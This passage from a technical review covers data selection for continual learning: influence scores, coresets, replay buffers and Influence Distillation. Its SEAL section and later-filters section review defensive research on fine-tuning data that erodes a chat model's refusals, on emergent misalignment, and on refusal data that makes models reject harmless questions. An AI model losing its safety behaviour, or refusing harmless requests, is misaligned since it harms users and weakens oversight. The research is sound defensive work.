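The score is the full influence formula, −vᵀ H⁻¹ g, where v is the gradient of the loss on the full dataset and H is the Hessian of the loss on the chosen examples. The inverse Hessian gives some protection against redundancy. Chosen examples add curvature in the directions they constrain, and the inverse Hessian shrinks gradient components in those directions, so a near-copy of a chosen example gets less credit.

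Each inverse-Hessian calculation for ResNet-18 took about a minute on a graphics processor, and the algorithm needs many. Borsos and colleagues replaced the network during selection with a neural tangent kernel, a simpler model that approximates how a very wide version of the network would learn. The simpler model has no more parameters than the coreset has examples. This made each step about 200 times faster, but the method still becomes slow above roughly 500 examples.

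The gains over random selection depended on the stream. On Split CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images and 1,000 training images per task, coresets reached 37.60% accuracy and uniform sampling 36.20%, with standard deviations of two to three points. On a version without task boundaries, coresets did not beat reservoir sampling. When the last task had ten times as many images as each of the others, coresets reached 33.98% and reservoir sampling 27.22%. A variant of reservoir sampling that balances the classes reached 32.25% on the same stream, so it achieved most of that gain without bilevel optimisation.

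When the data has no task boundaries, Borsos and colleagues divide the buffer into slots, each holding a coreset. When the buffer overflows, they merge two neighbouring slots and select a new coreset from the combined contents. After several merges the buffer contains coresets of coresets, and a discarded example can never return.

### How one round biases the next

Sun, Mu and Hua, a different group from the one that developed MetaSP, studied what happens over successive rounds of selection. Their method trains on each task for 50 epochs and updates the buffer with every batch in the last epoch. On Split CIFAR-10 with batches of 32, that is about 300 rounds of selection per task.

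In each round, the current buffer plus the new batch stand in for all the data seen so far. This combined set is both the pool of candidates and the validation set. The program starts with every example, computes each one's influence on the loss over the combined set, and drops the most harmful. It repeats this until m examples are left, which then become part of the validation set for the next round.

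To see the effect, take a candidate z′ in the next round. Let g′ be its gradient, v the summed gradient of the next validation set, and H the Hessian on the kept examples. The candidate's influence is −vᵀ H⁻¹ g′. Now suppose that the earlier round had given a little extra weight ε to an example z with gradient g_z. If z only appears in the validation set, v becomes v + ε g_z, and the candidate's influence becomes

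−(v + ε g_z)ᵀ H⁻¹ g′.

The derivative with respect to ε is the second-order influence of z on z′:

−g_zᵀ H⁻¹ g′.

This is the ordinary influence formula with the single example z in place of the validation set. If z and z′ have similar gradients, the value is negative, so the earlier choice of z makes z′ look more helpful. If their gradients point in opposing directions, z′ looks more harmful and the program is more likely to drop it.

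The model may also train on z in the next round, in which case the Hessian changes to H + ε H_z, where H_z is the Hessian of the loss on z alone. For small ε, the inverse is approximately H⁻¹ − ε H⁻¹ H_z H⁻¹. Writing s for H⁻¹ v, the second-order influence is then

−(g_z − H_z s)ᵀ H⁻¹ g′.

The new term reflects the curvature that z adds, but the attraction between similar examples remains in full.

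A chance difference in the buffer can grow into a bias over several rounds. Suppose H is the identity matrix and the gradients of the buffered examples sum to (0.8, 0.8). Each new batch contains an example p with gradient (1, 0.2) and an example q with gradient (0.2, 1), and each round has room for only one of them. The validation gradient is (2, 2), so p and q tie at −2.4. If the buffer happens to contain one more example, with gradient (0.5, 0), p scores −2.9 and q scores −2.5, and the program keeps p. In the next round, with an identical batch, the validation gradient is (3.5, 2.2), and p scores −3.94 and q scores −2.9. The extra example has led to a gap of 0.4 in the first round and 1.04 in the second.

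The same thing happens when the initial tilt comes from noise in the buffer's overall gradient rather than from one identifiable example. Sun, Mu and Hua expect such errors to average to zero in any single round. But an early error affects more rounds of selection than a late one, so the errors do not cancel over time, and the buffer becomes less diverse.

The derivation and the calculation above both hold the model's parameters fixed. In practice, training on p also lowers the loss on images like p, which shrinks their gradients and counteracts the attraction. The formulas therefore show that the feedback exists, but we need experiments to measure its strength.

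Part of the problem is that a learner that has to protect old tasks cannot draw fresh validation data from them. A recommender system that mainly needs to keep up with recent behaviour can avoid this by drawing its validation set from new data. In *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026), a music and podcast model trained every six months on a selected fifth of the new listening histories. In each round, the new histories were scored against 100 drawn at random from the latest month, so earlier selections did not affect what the validation set contained. Choosing by gradient similarity, with a penalty for resembling histories already picked, recovered 72% of the accuracy lost to changing tastes after one year and 78% after three, compared with 38% and 42% for random selection.

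### Penalising interference in advance

Sun, Mu and Hua's remedy is to choose each buffer so that it disturbs later scores as little as possible. Discarding an example changes its weight by −1, so the total change in the score of a future candidate z′ is approximately

Σ (g_z − μ H_z s)ᵀ H⁻¹ g′, summed over the discarded examples z.

The number μ, between 0 and 1, mixes the two versions of the second-order influence, because the program cannot know in advance which will apply. It also cannot know g′, since z′ has not arrived yet. But the size of a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the change is at most

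‖Σ (g_z − μ H_z s)‖ × ‖H⁻¹ g′‖.

The first factor depends on the current choice, and the second depends mainly on future data. Sun, Mu and Hua use the first factor as a penalty R. In each round, they minimise the summed influence of the kept examples plus ν R, where ν sets the strength of the penalty.

With μ = 0, R is the distance between the summed gradient of all the candidates and the summed gradient of those kept. Minimising this distance is called gradient matching, and *GCR* (Tiwari, Killamsetty and colleagues, 2022) uses it to select buffers. It limits the feedback because, if the gradients of the kept examples have the same sum as those of the full set, discarding the other examples does not change what the old data contribute to the next validation gradient.

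If every example had the same Hessian, a μ above 0 would require the kept gradients to match a shortened version of the full gradient. A set whose gradients all point the same way would overshoot this target, so the penalty favours including some examples whose gradients point in other directions. A larger μ therefore encourages diversity. Sun, Mu and Hua used μ = 0.5 by default.

The penalty depends on the whole set, so the program cannot score each example separately. It uses a linear approximation, which it recalculates as examples drop out. It also uses the neural tangent kernel, following Borsos and colleagues. The penalty adds little computation. A full run on Split CIFAR-10 took 1.74 hours with it and 1.69 without, compared with 2.03 for MetaSP and 0.92 for plain replay.

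### How much the penalty gains

The table gives final average accuracy (%) in the class-incremental setting. "Plain influence" is the same selection procedure without the penalty. The MetaSP figures are for the version with influence-based storage. Unlike MetaSP, the two selection methods do not change the example weights during training.

| Benchmark | Stored images | Plain influence | MetaSP | With penalty |
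|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-10 | 300 | 41.76 | 43.76 | 48.62 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 500 | 47.14 | 50.10 | 53.07 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 500 | 17.49 | 19.28 | 21.15 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 22.75 | 25.72 | 27.99 |
| Split Mini-ImageNet | 500 | 12.08 | 12.74 | 13.63 |
| Split Mini-ImageNet | 1,000 | 14.64 | 14.54 | 16.15 |

The penalty improved accuracy in every row, by almost seven points on Split CIFAR-10 with 300 images. Even without it, influence selection beat plain replay there by about 7.6 points, whereas influence-based and random storage differed by only about one point in MetaSP's tests. One likely reason is that selection with a Hessian discounts redundant images, which MetaSP's one-step scores cannot do.

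Two simpler penalties together gave about three quarters of the full penalty's improvement over plain influence selection. On class-incremental Split CIFAR-10 with 500 images, plain influence selection reached 47.14%. Adding gradient matching gave 49.86%, adding a separate diversity penalty gave 50.59%, and adding both gave 51.61%. The full penalty, which includes the Hessian term, reached 53.07%, but the extra 1.5 points are close to the standard deviation between runs. Selecting without influence scores did worse, with 39.56% for gradient matching alone and 43.94% for gradient diversity alone.

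MetaSP outperformed the penalty in one of the paper's settings, task-incremental Split CIFAR-100 with 1,000 stored images, by 76.14% to 74.27%. Sun, Mu and Hua suggest that a large buffer reduces the interference by itself. This is at best a partial explanation, because the penalty beat MetaSP by more than two points with the same buffer size in the class-incremental setting. MetaSP's weighting may help separate the classes within a task, as it did on this benchmark with 500 images.

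To check that influence scores drift, Sun, Mu and Hua used a large reservoir-sampled buffer as a reference, because retraining without each example would have taken too much computation. They measured how well its ranking of examples agreed with the ranking from each small buffer. Under plain influence selection, the rankings soon moved away from the reference, but adding the penalty kept agreement higher. This supports the feedback explanation, though the reference ranking is itself only an estimate of each example's true effect.

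The gains were smaller under a different protocol, which used task-incremental CIFAR-100 with 20 tasks and far fewer epochs. Influence selection reached 60.0% without the penalty and 61.2% with it, compared with 60.1% for Borsos and colleagues' coresets and 60.9% for gradient matching. Changing the loss can also improve accuracy more than changing the buffer. On class-incremental Split CIFAR-10 with 500 stored images, ER-ACE, a version of replay that treats the losses on new and stored images separately, reached 56.86%. Ordinary replay with the penalised selection reached 52.81%, and combining ER-ACE with that selection reached 60.57%.

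### Noisy examples

Influence-based selection can also go wrong by favouring mislabelled or ambiguous examples. Tong, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Coreset Selection via Reducible Loss in Continual Learning* that such examples have a high loss even for a model trained on all the data, so they contribute heavily to the outer loss. A greedy selector tends to store them because doing so appears to reduce that loss.

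Their alternative compares two models. The small model trains on the examples selected so far, and the reference model trains on the whole current task. An example's "reducible loss" is its loss under the small model minus its loss under the reference model. Suppose a clear image has a loss of 2.0 under the small model and 0.1 under the reference model, while a mislabelled one has losses of 4.0 and 3.8. The scores are 1.9 and 0.2, so the program selects the clear image, although the mislabelled one has the higher loss under the small model. Scoring needs no gradients or Hessians, but the program has to train the reference model and retrain the small model as the set grows.

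Tong and colleagues call the reference a holdout model, although it trains on the same examples that it helps to score. The filter therefore works only if this model has not memorised the wrong labels. If the model had learned the mislabelled image well enough to reduce its loss on that image to 0.1, the image would score 3.9 and be chosen first. In another version, Tong and colleagues account for earlier tasks by adding the buffer to the reference model's training data, so earlier selections again influence later ones.

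### Selection without the learner's gradients

Yanowsky and Weinshall (2026), in *Leveraging Complementary Embeddings for Replay Selection in Continual Learning with Small Buffers*, argue that a classifier's internal representation specialises in the current classes and compresses differences that later tasks may need. They combine it with a second representation that another network learns without labels, and pick images that cover the dense regions of both. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks and ER-ACE as the learner, the gain over random selection within each class was larger with a smaller buffer. Accuracy averaged over the whole sequence was 48.32% against 41.31% with 100 stored images, and 66.96% against 64.21% with 2,000.

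Shanbhag and colleagues choose replay images without using any signal from the learner. A frozen, pretrained network turns each image into a vector. Their method divides the buffer equally among the classes and, within each class, picks images that represent many others, giving less weight to isolated images and near-duplicates. Earlier selections still limit what later rounds can choose from, but drift in the learner's gradients can no longer distort the scores.

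In a task-incremental test on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, this method reached 49.49% accuracy with 200 stored images, compared with 44.13% for the strongest bilevel method and 42.11% for uniform sampling. However, the method relies heavily on its fixed network, which was trained on ImageNet, the source of Tiny-ImageNet's images, so the network had already learned to distinguish the classes in the test. On a balanced stream from CIFAR-100, which does not come from ImageNet, this method and the bilevel one both reached about 61.6%, compared with 58.99% for uniform sampling.

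On an imbalanced version of the CIFAR-100 stream, with 100 stored images, uniform sampling reached 44.73%, the bilevel method 47.30% and Shanbhag and colleagues' method 54.88%. Random selection with an equal share of the buffer for each class reached 52.89%. Equal shares alone therefore gave about four fifths of the new method's gain over uniform sampling. They also beat the bilevel method by more than five points, and selecting the examples required no gradients.

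## SEAL: fine-tuning a language model without losing its safety training

Companies train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and some let customers fine-tune them on their own data. Fine-tuning often weakens the refusals, even when the customer's data contains nothing harmful. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat this as catastrophic forgetting, with safe behaviour as the old task and the customer's data as the new one. A two-task experiment reviewed in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports this view, because models lost more safety when task training came after safety training than before it.

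SEAL's setting differs from the image benchmarks in two ways. The provider still has its safety data, so the old-task validation set can contain many thousands of examples instead of the few hundred that fit in a buffer. But the new data may directly contradict the old task, because a customer can upload examples of a model complying with requests it should refuse.

Alssum and colleagues adapted six continual-learning methods to three families of language models. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, these methods consistently lowered the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model complies with. The best was a form of replay called DER, which stores harmful prompts with the safe model's raw output scores and penalises the fine-tuned model for drifting from those scores. This kind of replay protects the safety training without identifying which of the customer's examples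 damage it. *SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead ranks the customer's examples and removes the worst.

### The objective

SEAL gives each of the N fine-tuning examples a score ωᵢ. A softmax function turns the scores into example weights σᵢ(ω), which are positive and sum to one. SEAL then looks for the scores that minimise

(1/M) Σ ℓ(θ*(ω); z), summed over the M examples z of a safe dataset,

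where θ*(ω) stands for the parameters that minimise the weighted fine-tuning loss (1/N) Σ σᵢ(ω) ℓ(θ; zᵢ). This is a bilevel optimisation with the scores as the outer variables, and the safe dataset serves as the old-task validation set.

Unlike MetaSP, SEAL has no validation set for the new task. Its outer loss measures only stability, so teaching the customer's task well does not raise an example's score. Plasticity depends on the later steps, in which SEAL discards the weights, keeps a fixed share of the top-ranked examples, and fine-tunes the original safe model on them in the ordinary way.

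### A penalty in place of second derivatives

To improve the scores directly, the program would need to know how the trained parameters θ*(ω) shift when a score changes. As in the influence function, that calculation requires an inverse Hessian. Shen and colleagues avoid it by letting the model and the scores vary separately, and adding a penalty whenever the model is not the one that the scores would produce:

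p(ω, θ) = (1/N) [ Σ σᵢ(ω) ℓ(θ; zᵢ) − min Σ σᵢ(ω) ℓ(θ′; zᵢ) ],

where the minimum is over all possible parameters θ′. The first sum is the current model's weighted loss, and the second is the lowest weighted loss that any model could reach. The penalty is never negative, and it is zero only if the current model solves the inner problem. The program minimises

(1 − γ) × safe loss + γ × p(ω, θ),

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. A larger γ keeps the solution closer to that of the original problem.

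The second sum still contains a trained model, whose parameters θ̂ minimise the weighted loss and so depend on the scores. By Danskin's theorem, the minimum can be differentiated with respect to the scores while holding θ̂ fixed. Changing a score affects the minimum directly, through the weights, and indirectly, by shifting θ̂. The indirect effect is the gradient of the weighted loss at θ̂ multiplied by the shift, and that gradient is zero at a minimum. Calculating the remaining direct effect requires the losses at θ̂ but no second derivatives.

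### Three alternating updates

The program keeps two copies of the model, both of which start from the safe model. At each iteration it draws one safe example and one fine-tuning example z_j, and then makes three updates:

1. The anchored copy θ takes a step on both examples, with the gradient (1 − γ) ∇ℓ(θ; z_safe) + γ σ_j ∇ℓ(θ; z_j).
2. The unanchored copy θ̂ takes a step on the fine-tuning example alone, with the gradient σ_j ∇ℓ(θ̂; z_j).
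3. The scores change by −α [ℓ(θ; z_j) − ℓ(θ̂; z_j)] ∇σ_j(ω), where α is the learning rate for the scores.

The models and the scores therefore develop side by side, a warm start that has risks of its own.

The bracket in the third update is the gap between the two copies' losses on the same example. Both copies train on the customer's data, but only the anchored copy is also trained to fit the safe data. If the anchored copy fits an example worse than the other copy does, the example probably conflicts with the safe data, and its score falls. The score rises if the anchored copy fits the example better.

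Suppose three fine-tuning examples have equal scores, so each has a weight of one third. One of them is a reply that complies with a dangerous request, and its loss is 2.5 under the anchored copy and 0.9 under the unanchored one. With α = 1, the gap of 1.6 lowers that example's score by 0.36 and raises the other two by 0.18 each, because one softmax weight can fall only if others rise. The example's weight drops from 0.33 to 0.23.

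When the penalty is strong (γ close to 1), this gap is approximately a multiple of the example's influence on the safe loss. The safe data then moves the anchored copy only slightly away from the unanchored one, by approximately −λ H⁻¹ v, where λ = (1 − γ)/γ, v is the gradient of the safe loss and H is the Hessian of the weighted fine-tuning loss. The dot product of this displacement with the example's gradient g gives a loss gap of about −λ vᵀ H⁻¹ g, which is λ times the influence. Two ordinary loss calculations can therefore estimate the influence, up to the factor λ, without computing an inverse Hessian.

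The experiments, however, used a weak penalty. Shen and colleagues started γ at 0 and raised it by 0.02 or 0.03 per epoch for two or three epochs, so it stayed below 0.1. The anchored copy therefore trained almost entirely on the safe dataset, and its loss on each fine-tuning example mainly reflects how closely the example resembles that dataset.

### The single-copy variant

A second copy of a large model takes a lot of memory, so Shen and colleagues also offer a version without it, which they used in their experiments. They assume that the model is large enough to fit every fine-tuning example almost perfectly. The minimum in the penalty is then close to zero, and the score update becomes −α ℓ(θ; z_j) ∇σ_j(ω), which uses only the anchored copy's loss. Because the loss is positive, every update lowers the score of the example it draws, so an example can move up the ranking only if its score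 falls less than the others' scores.

The second copy served a similar purpose to the reference model in Tong and colleagues' reducible loss. It separates examples that are hard for any model from examples that conflict with the safe data. Suppose a dangerous reply has losses of 1.5 and 0.7 under the two copies, and a difficult but harmless answer has losses of 3.0 and 2.9. The two-copy version uses the gaps, 0.8 and 0.1, so it lowers the dangerous reply's weight more. The single-copy version uses 1.5 and 3.0, so it lowers the harmless answer's weight more.

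The assumption behind the shortcut is also doubtful for text. A reply can be worded in many ways, so a model has to memorise a particular wording to bring its loss close to zero. Most of the experiments trained only about seven million added parameters for two or three epochs, using LoRA, which leaves the original network frozen.

The lowest-ranked examples that Shen and colleagues print for one model fit this concern. One is a reply that complies with a question about training a dog to attack people. Another is a correct but patronising answer to a harmless reading question, and a third is a plain statement that the European University Association has its headquarters in Brussels. The ranking put a harmful example near the bottom along with others that were only unusual or slightly flawed.

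### Results on two models

For their main tests, Shen and colleagues built a fine-tuning set called RedOrca from 90,000 instructions and answers in SlimOrca, a general instruction-following dataset, and 22,000 potentially unsafe exchanges from a dataset the AI company Anthropic made by having people try to provoke harmful replies. SEAL kept 80% of the examples.

The three test sets were Anthropic HH, which consists of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness; the SlimOrca test set, which covers the customer's task; and HEx-PHI, which contains harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of a reference model trained on all of RedOrca. The win rate is the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model being tested to the reference, so 50 means no change from ordinary fine-tuning.

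The baselines were DSIR, SafeInstr and random selection of 80% of the data. DSIR selects examples whose word patterns resemble those of the safe dataset. SafeInstr trains on all the data plus 2–3% added safety examples. The table gives win rates (%) for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and for Merlinite-7B, which is derived from Mistral-7B.

| Method | Llama-3: HH | Llama-3: SlimOrca | Llama-3: HEx-PHI | Merlinite: HH | Merlinite: SlimOrca | Merlinite: HEx-PHI |
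|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 50.78 | 50.80 | 56.31 | 60.00 | 55.00 | 49.97 |
| DSIR | 57.57 | 55.84 | 53.95 | 62.34 | 52.97 | 56.37 |
| SafeInstr | 57.97 | 54.22 | 64.49 | 64.38 | 53.59 | 62.85 |
| SEAL | 60.22 | 53.88 | 69.29 | 76.72 | 55.78 | 61.50 |
| SEAL with SafeInstr | 67.19 | 53.91 | 77.28 | 76.41 | 53.75 | 64.87 |

Averaged over the three test sets, SEAL's win rate was 8.5 points higher than random selection's on Llama-3 and 9.7 points higher on Merlinite. Most of the gain came from the two safety tests. On SlimOrca, SEAL led random selection by three points on Llama-3 and by less than one point on Merlinite. SafeInstr, which needs no selector, came close to SEAL on HEx-PHI for Llama-3 and slightly beat it for Merlinite. Adding SafeInstr's examples to SEAL's selection raised the HEx-PHI score on both models.

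Results were weaker on Pythia-2.8B, a smaller model that Shen and colleagues first had to train for safety. SEAL's average win rate was about five points above that of random selection, but random selection was slightly better on HEx-PHI (55.51% against 54.51%), and SEAL did not improve on ordinary fine-tuning on SlimOrca (49.53%). Shen and colleagues suggest that a weaker starting model suffers more when the filter removes good examples by mistake.

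### How much data to keep, and which model chooses it

Shen and colleagues varied the share of data kept for fine-tuning Merlinite and found that safety stayed close to the original model's for any share from 20% to 80%. When they kept 20%, however, SEAL's selector was no better for safety than random selection. Average win rates on the two safety tests rose over ordinary fine-tuning by 14.2 to 14.5 points with SEAL and by 15.2 points with random selection. A random fifth of RedOrca still contains about 4,400 potentially unsafe examples, so the gain probably comes from the shorter training, which moves the model less far from its safe starting point.

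SEAL had a much clearer advantage over random selection when 80% of the data was kept. Safety improved by 19.1 points with SEAL's usual selector for Merlinite and by 5.0 points with random selection. On SlimOrca, the gains were similar, at 5.8 and 5.0 points.

In all of these runs, a different model selected Merlinite's training data. The usual selector used Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and another used Pythia-2.8B. At 80%, the Pythia selector gave a safety gain of 15.7 points, far ahead of random selection. Data selected by one model can therefore help another, but without a comparison with Merlinite's own selection, it is unclear how much of the benefit is lost in the transfer. Training the Phi-3 selector took 20 hours and training the Pythia selector took 14, while ordinary fine-tuning on the whole dataset took 16. The selector's training time is easier to justify if several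 models will use the same filtered dataset.

### The safe set and the test set share a source

The safe dataset in the main experiments was a withheld part of SlimOrca containing 112,000 examples. SlimOrca also supplied one of the three test sets and the 90,000 ordinary examples in RedOrca. The anchored copy that produced the ranking trained on the safe examples, but the final model did not.

SEAL therefore had to separate SlimOrca text from text from elsewhere, guided by a large sample of SlimOrca. A selector could do this well by recognising the style of SlimOrca answers, without measuring harm. SEAL also kept 80% of the data, which nearly matches SlimOrca's 80.4% share of RedOrca. At that setting, a selector that recognised the source perfectly would remove every potentially unsafe example and almost nothing else. A provider would not normally know the right share in advance.

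This overlap makes the SlimOrca result an easy test of whether selection preserves usefulness. It doesn't explain the safety gains, because HEx-PHI comes from elsewhere and the filtered models did much better on it. SEAL also beat DSIR on both safety tests for both models, although DSIR selected data to match the same safe dataset, so SEAL's selector probably learned more than vocabulary. The experiments show that SEAL can remove a block of unsafe data when the provider has a good sample of the safe part, but not that it can find a harmful answer written in the style of SlimOrca or keep a harmless one written in another style.

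In one experiment, Shen and colleagues took the fine-tuning data and the safe set from different sources. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 49,900 harmless examples from OpenOrca, the larger collection behind SlimOrca, and used the same number from Alpaca-Cleaned, another instruction dataset, as the safe set. With 90% of the data kept, SEAL's average win rate was 1.5 points above ordinary fine-tuning, and random selection's was 0.8 points above it. Random selection did slightly better on HEx-PHI. The fine-tuning data contained no planted harmful examples for SEAL to remove, so its small gain could be due either to the clean data or to the safe set coming from a different source. Testing SEAL on a mix of harmless and harmful examples, with a safe set from a third source, would separate the two explanations.

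### Later filters

*Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives the closest successor to SEAL, the Bayesian Data Scheduler, from probability theory. Its weight update has almost the same form as SEAL's, including the loss gap between a safety-aware model and a safety-agnostic one, and its practical version also drops the safety-agnostic model. Unlike SEAL's, its safe dataset pairs harmful prompts with safe answers, so the outer loss measures refusal directly. The customer also gets the model that trained alongside the weights, with no separate fine-tuning on a selected subset. In tests on three models and five downstream datasets, harmfulness stayed low as the share of harmful data varied widely.

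A refusal dataset can make a model too cautious, since a model that refused every request would still fit the data well. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports this problem with the simpler remedy of adding more safety examples to the fine-tuning data. This helped only up to a point, after which the model began to reject harmless queries.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) return to the one-step influence score in *GradShield*. They measure safety by the first word of the reply to a harmful prompt, because in the models they studied a refusal usually begins with "I" and compliance with "Sure". The safety score is the model's output score for "I" minus its output score for "Sure". The more a training step on an example would lower this score, the more harmful they consider the example. They compute each example's effect once, on the original safe model, which takes about as long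 as one epoch of fine-tuning. They then remove the examples whose harmfulness is above a threshold, retrain, and adjust the threshold if the model fails a safety check.

In the main test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs. Fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from 4% to 98%. With SEAL it was still 98%, compared with 7% with the content filter Llama Guard and 1% with GradShield. The quality of the summaries was almost the same in all four cases. Another test replaced the harmful pairs with examples from Anthropic's collection of provoked replies, the source of the unsafe part of RedOrca. These raised the attack success rate to only 16%. SEAL reduced it to 15%, GradShield to 6%, and adding safety examples with SafeInstr to zero.

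That comparison counts against SEAL but is not conclusive. Hu, Huang and colleagues describe how they set up the other competing methods but not SEAL, whose result depends on the safe dataset and the share of examples kept. They also treat the safety evaluation as a gold standard and exclude attacks designed to get around it. They count a reply as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list, and they did not test whether the fine-tuned model refuses harmless questions. The filter worked only when the scoring model was still safe. After that model had trained on harmful data, its scores no longer separated harmful examples from harmless ones.

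Filters that compare internal representations avoid computing per-example gradients. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) measures how similar the model's internal representation of each fine-tuning example is to those of a reference set. In *DataShield* (2026), this filter and a new representation-based one did better than other approaches at removing the riskiest fifth of 10,000 examples from ordinary instruction datasets. Some models were still much less safe after fine-tuning on the filtered data than before it.

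Fine-tuning on all of the selected Alpaca examples did little obvious harm to Llama 3 but severely damaged the safety of Qwen2.5. This weakens the case for reusing one model's selection with every other model. A separate method with the same name, *DataShield* (2026), uses several safe models together to estimate risk. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* selects individual tokens (words or parts of words) by comparing two models' losses on each one, because dropping whole examples often gives a poor balance between safety and usefulness.

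### A safe dataset measures only the behaviour it contains

All of these methods use a measurable proxy for safety. In SEAL's main experiments it is the loss on ordinary SlimOrca answers, in the Bayesian Data Scheduler it is the loss on safe answers to harmful prompts, and in GradShield it is the choice between two opening words. Each proxy can improve while some other part of safe behaviour gets worse. For example, SEAL's outer loss would not change if the model refused fewer harmful requests but its ordinary answers stayed the same. Using a refusal dataset instead would not penalise a model that stops answering harmless questions.

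Scores can still generalise somewhat beyond the prompts used to compute them. Hu, Huang and colleagues scored examples with single harmful prompts and found a correlation of 0.92 with the average over nine others. The choice of prompt therefore mattered little, although all ten came from AdvBench, which also supplied the test questions. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model misbehave more broadly. Influence scores based on half of the evaluation questions worked as well for filtering as scores based on all of them, and scores from one type of question transferred reasonably well to others. These results suggest that scores can generalise to new questions about a kind of misbehaviour already in the evaluation, but they don't show the same for kinds that the evaluation lacks.

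A broader safe dataset would help. It could include refusals, answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous, and examples of the customer's task, so that the outer loss also partly measures plasticity. The tests need to be broad as well. Luo and colleagues deleted, reweighted or rewrote influential examples, and checked for side effects on separate safety and usefulness benchmarks. They caution that better scores on these benchmarks are not evidence of comprehensive safety in use.

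Two papers from late 2026 show that the problem goes beyond coverage. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that the same examples can have little effect in one training set and a large effect in another, so an example's score computed in one mixture of data may not hold in another.

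## Selecting data for language models that are fine-tuned in stages

SEAL filters one customer's data once, but developers often fine-tune the same language model repeatedly, for example on general instructions, then mathematics, then code. At each stage they may be able to train on only a small part of the available data. Influence scores could guide the choice if they took much less computation than the training they save. Calculating them directly takes too much, because computing a separate gradient for every candidate is about as much work as an epoch of training on the whole pool. Each stored gradient is also as large as the model.

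### Influence Distillation

Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation*, start with a pseudo-update, as MetaSP does, but keep one more term of the approximation. The model takes one step on a pool of N examples with weights w, and the validation set is a small sample of the target task. The change in the validation loss is then proportional to

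−pᵀw + (α/2) wᵀQw,

where α is the learning rate. The entry pᵢ is the dot product of example i's gradient with the validation gradient. It equals the one-step influence divided by −α, so a positive pᵢ marks a helpful example. The entry Qᵢⱼ is gᵢᵀ H gⱼ / N, where H is the Hessian of the validation loss. It is large when examples i and j push the model the same way along a direction of steep curvature, so the second term penalises redundancy.

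The weights that minimise this expression are Q⁻¹p/α. In a test on a small linear model, they were highly irregular and stopped being useful after one training step. Nikdan and colleagues therefore require the weights to be non-negative and to sum to N, and add a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² that spreads the weight over more examples.

They then drop Q. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they found the second term negligible at learning rates up to 0.0001, which covers normal fine-tuning. The solution becomes

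wᵢ = max(0, (pᵢ + τ)/λ),

where τ is the number that makes the weights sum to N. For the earlier examples a, b and c with the new-task validation gradient, p is (−0.5, 1, −1.5). With λ = 0.4, b gets the whole weight of 3. With λ = 1 the weights are 0.75, 2.25 and 0, and with λ = 5 all three examples get some weight. To select k examples, the program searches for the λ that leaves exactly k weights above zero.

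These are always the k examples with the highest p, so the second-order derivation reduces to ranking by gradient similarity, without the redundancy penalty. Two adjustments partly make up for this. The program scales all gradients to the same length, because long answers tend to have smaller gradients and raw dot products would favour short ones. It also scores the pool against each validation example separately, then cycles through the validation examples, adding the best remaining match for each to the selection.

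The main saving comes from computing gradients for only a few "landmark" examples:

1. The program briefly trains the model on 10,000 random examples, because gradients are unstable at the very start of fine-tuning.
2. For every example in the pool, it calculates how the output of the model's first four blocks would change if their parameters moved in two random directions. This needs no backward pass and gives each example a short vector, its embedding.
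3. It picks 4,096 landmarks at random and computes their full gradients. A random projection compresses each one to 131,072 numbers while roughly preserving dot products.
4. It approximates every other example's embedding as a combination of landmark embeddings, and applies the same combination to the landmarks' scores.
5. It selects the examples, resets the model and fine-tunes it on them.

For instance, if an example's embedding is 0.7 times one landmark's plus 0.3 times another's, and the landmarks have influences of −0.2 and 0.1, the example's estimated influence is −0.11. This assumes that the gradients are related in the same way as the embeddings. Nikdan and colleagues don't expect to recover each gradient accurately, but they prove that the weights can still be close to correct if the errors average to zero and the gradients have many dimensions. In most of their tests, the short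 embeddings gave similar accuracy to embeddings made from the true gradients.

The main experiments selected 10,000 examples from a random sample of 200,000 from Tulu V2, a mixture of instruction datasets. The table shows the average gain in accuracy over random selection, in percentage points, across six tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and reading. RDS+ is a competing method that compares the model's internal representations of the examples.

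| Model | RDS+ | Influence Distillation | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 1.85 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 1.65 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.28 | 6.52 | 7.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.28 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

On Llama2-7B, Influence Distillation matched training on all the data and selected examples with less than a third of the computation RDS+ needed, not counting the initial training. The large gain on Qwen2.5-1.5B came almost entirely from one reading test, where accuracy rose from 16.5% to 54.4% with a standard deviation of 13 points. The average gain on the other five tests was about a quarter of a point.

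Nikdan and colleagues use the weights only to select examples. When they also weighted the training loss with them on Llama2-7B, the average gain fell from 1.93 to 1.48 points. This drop is small compared with the variation between runs, but it gives no support for weighting the selected examples.

The objective also includes only the target task, like MetaSP's new-task scores without the old-task scores. It therefore does not limit forgetting unless the developer puts old-task examples in the validation set.

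### Reusing gradients and selecting at every step

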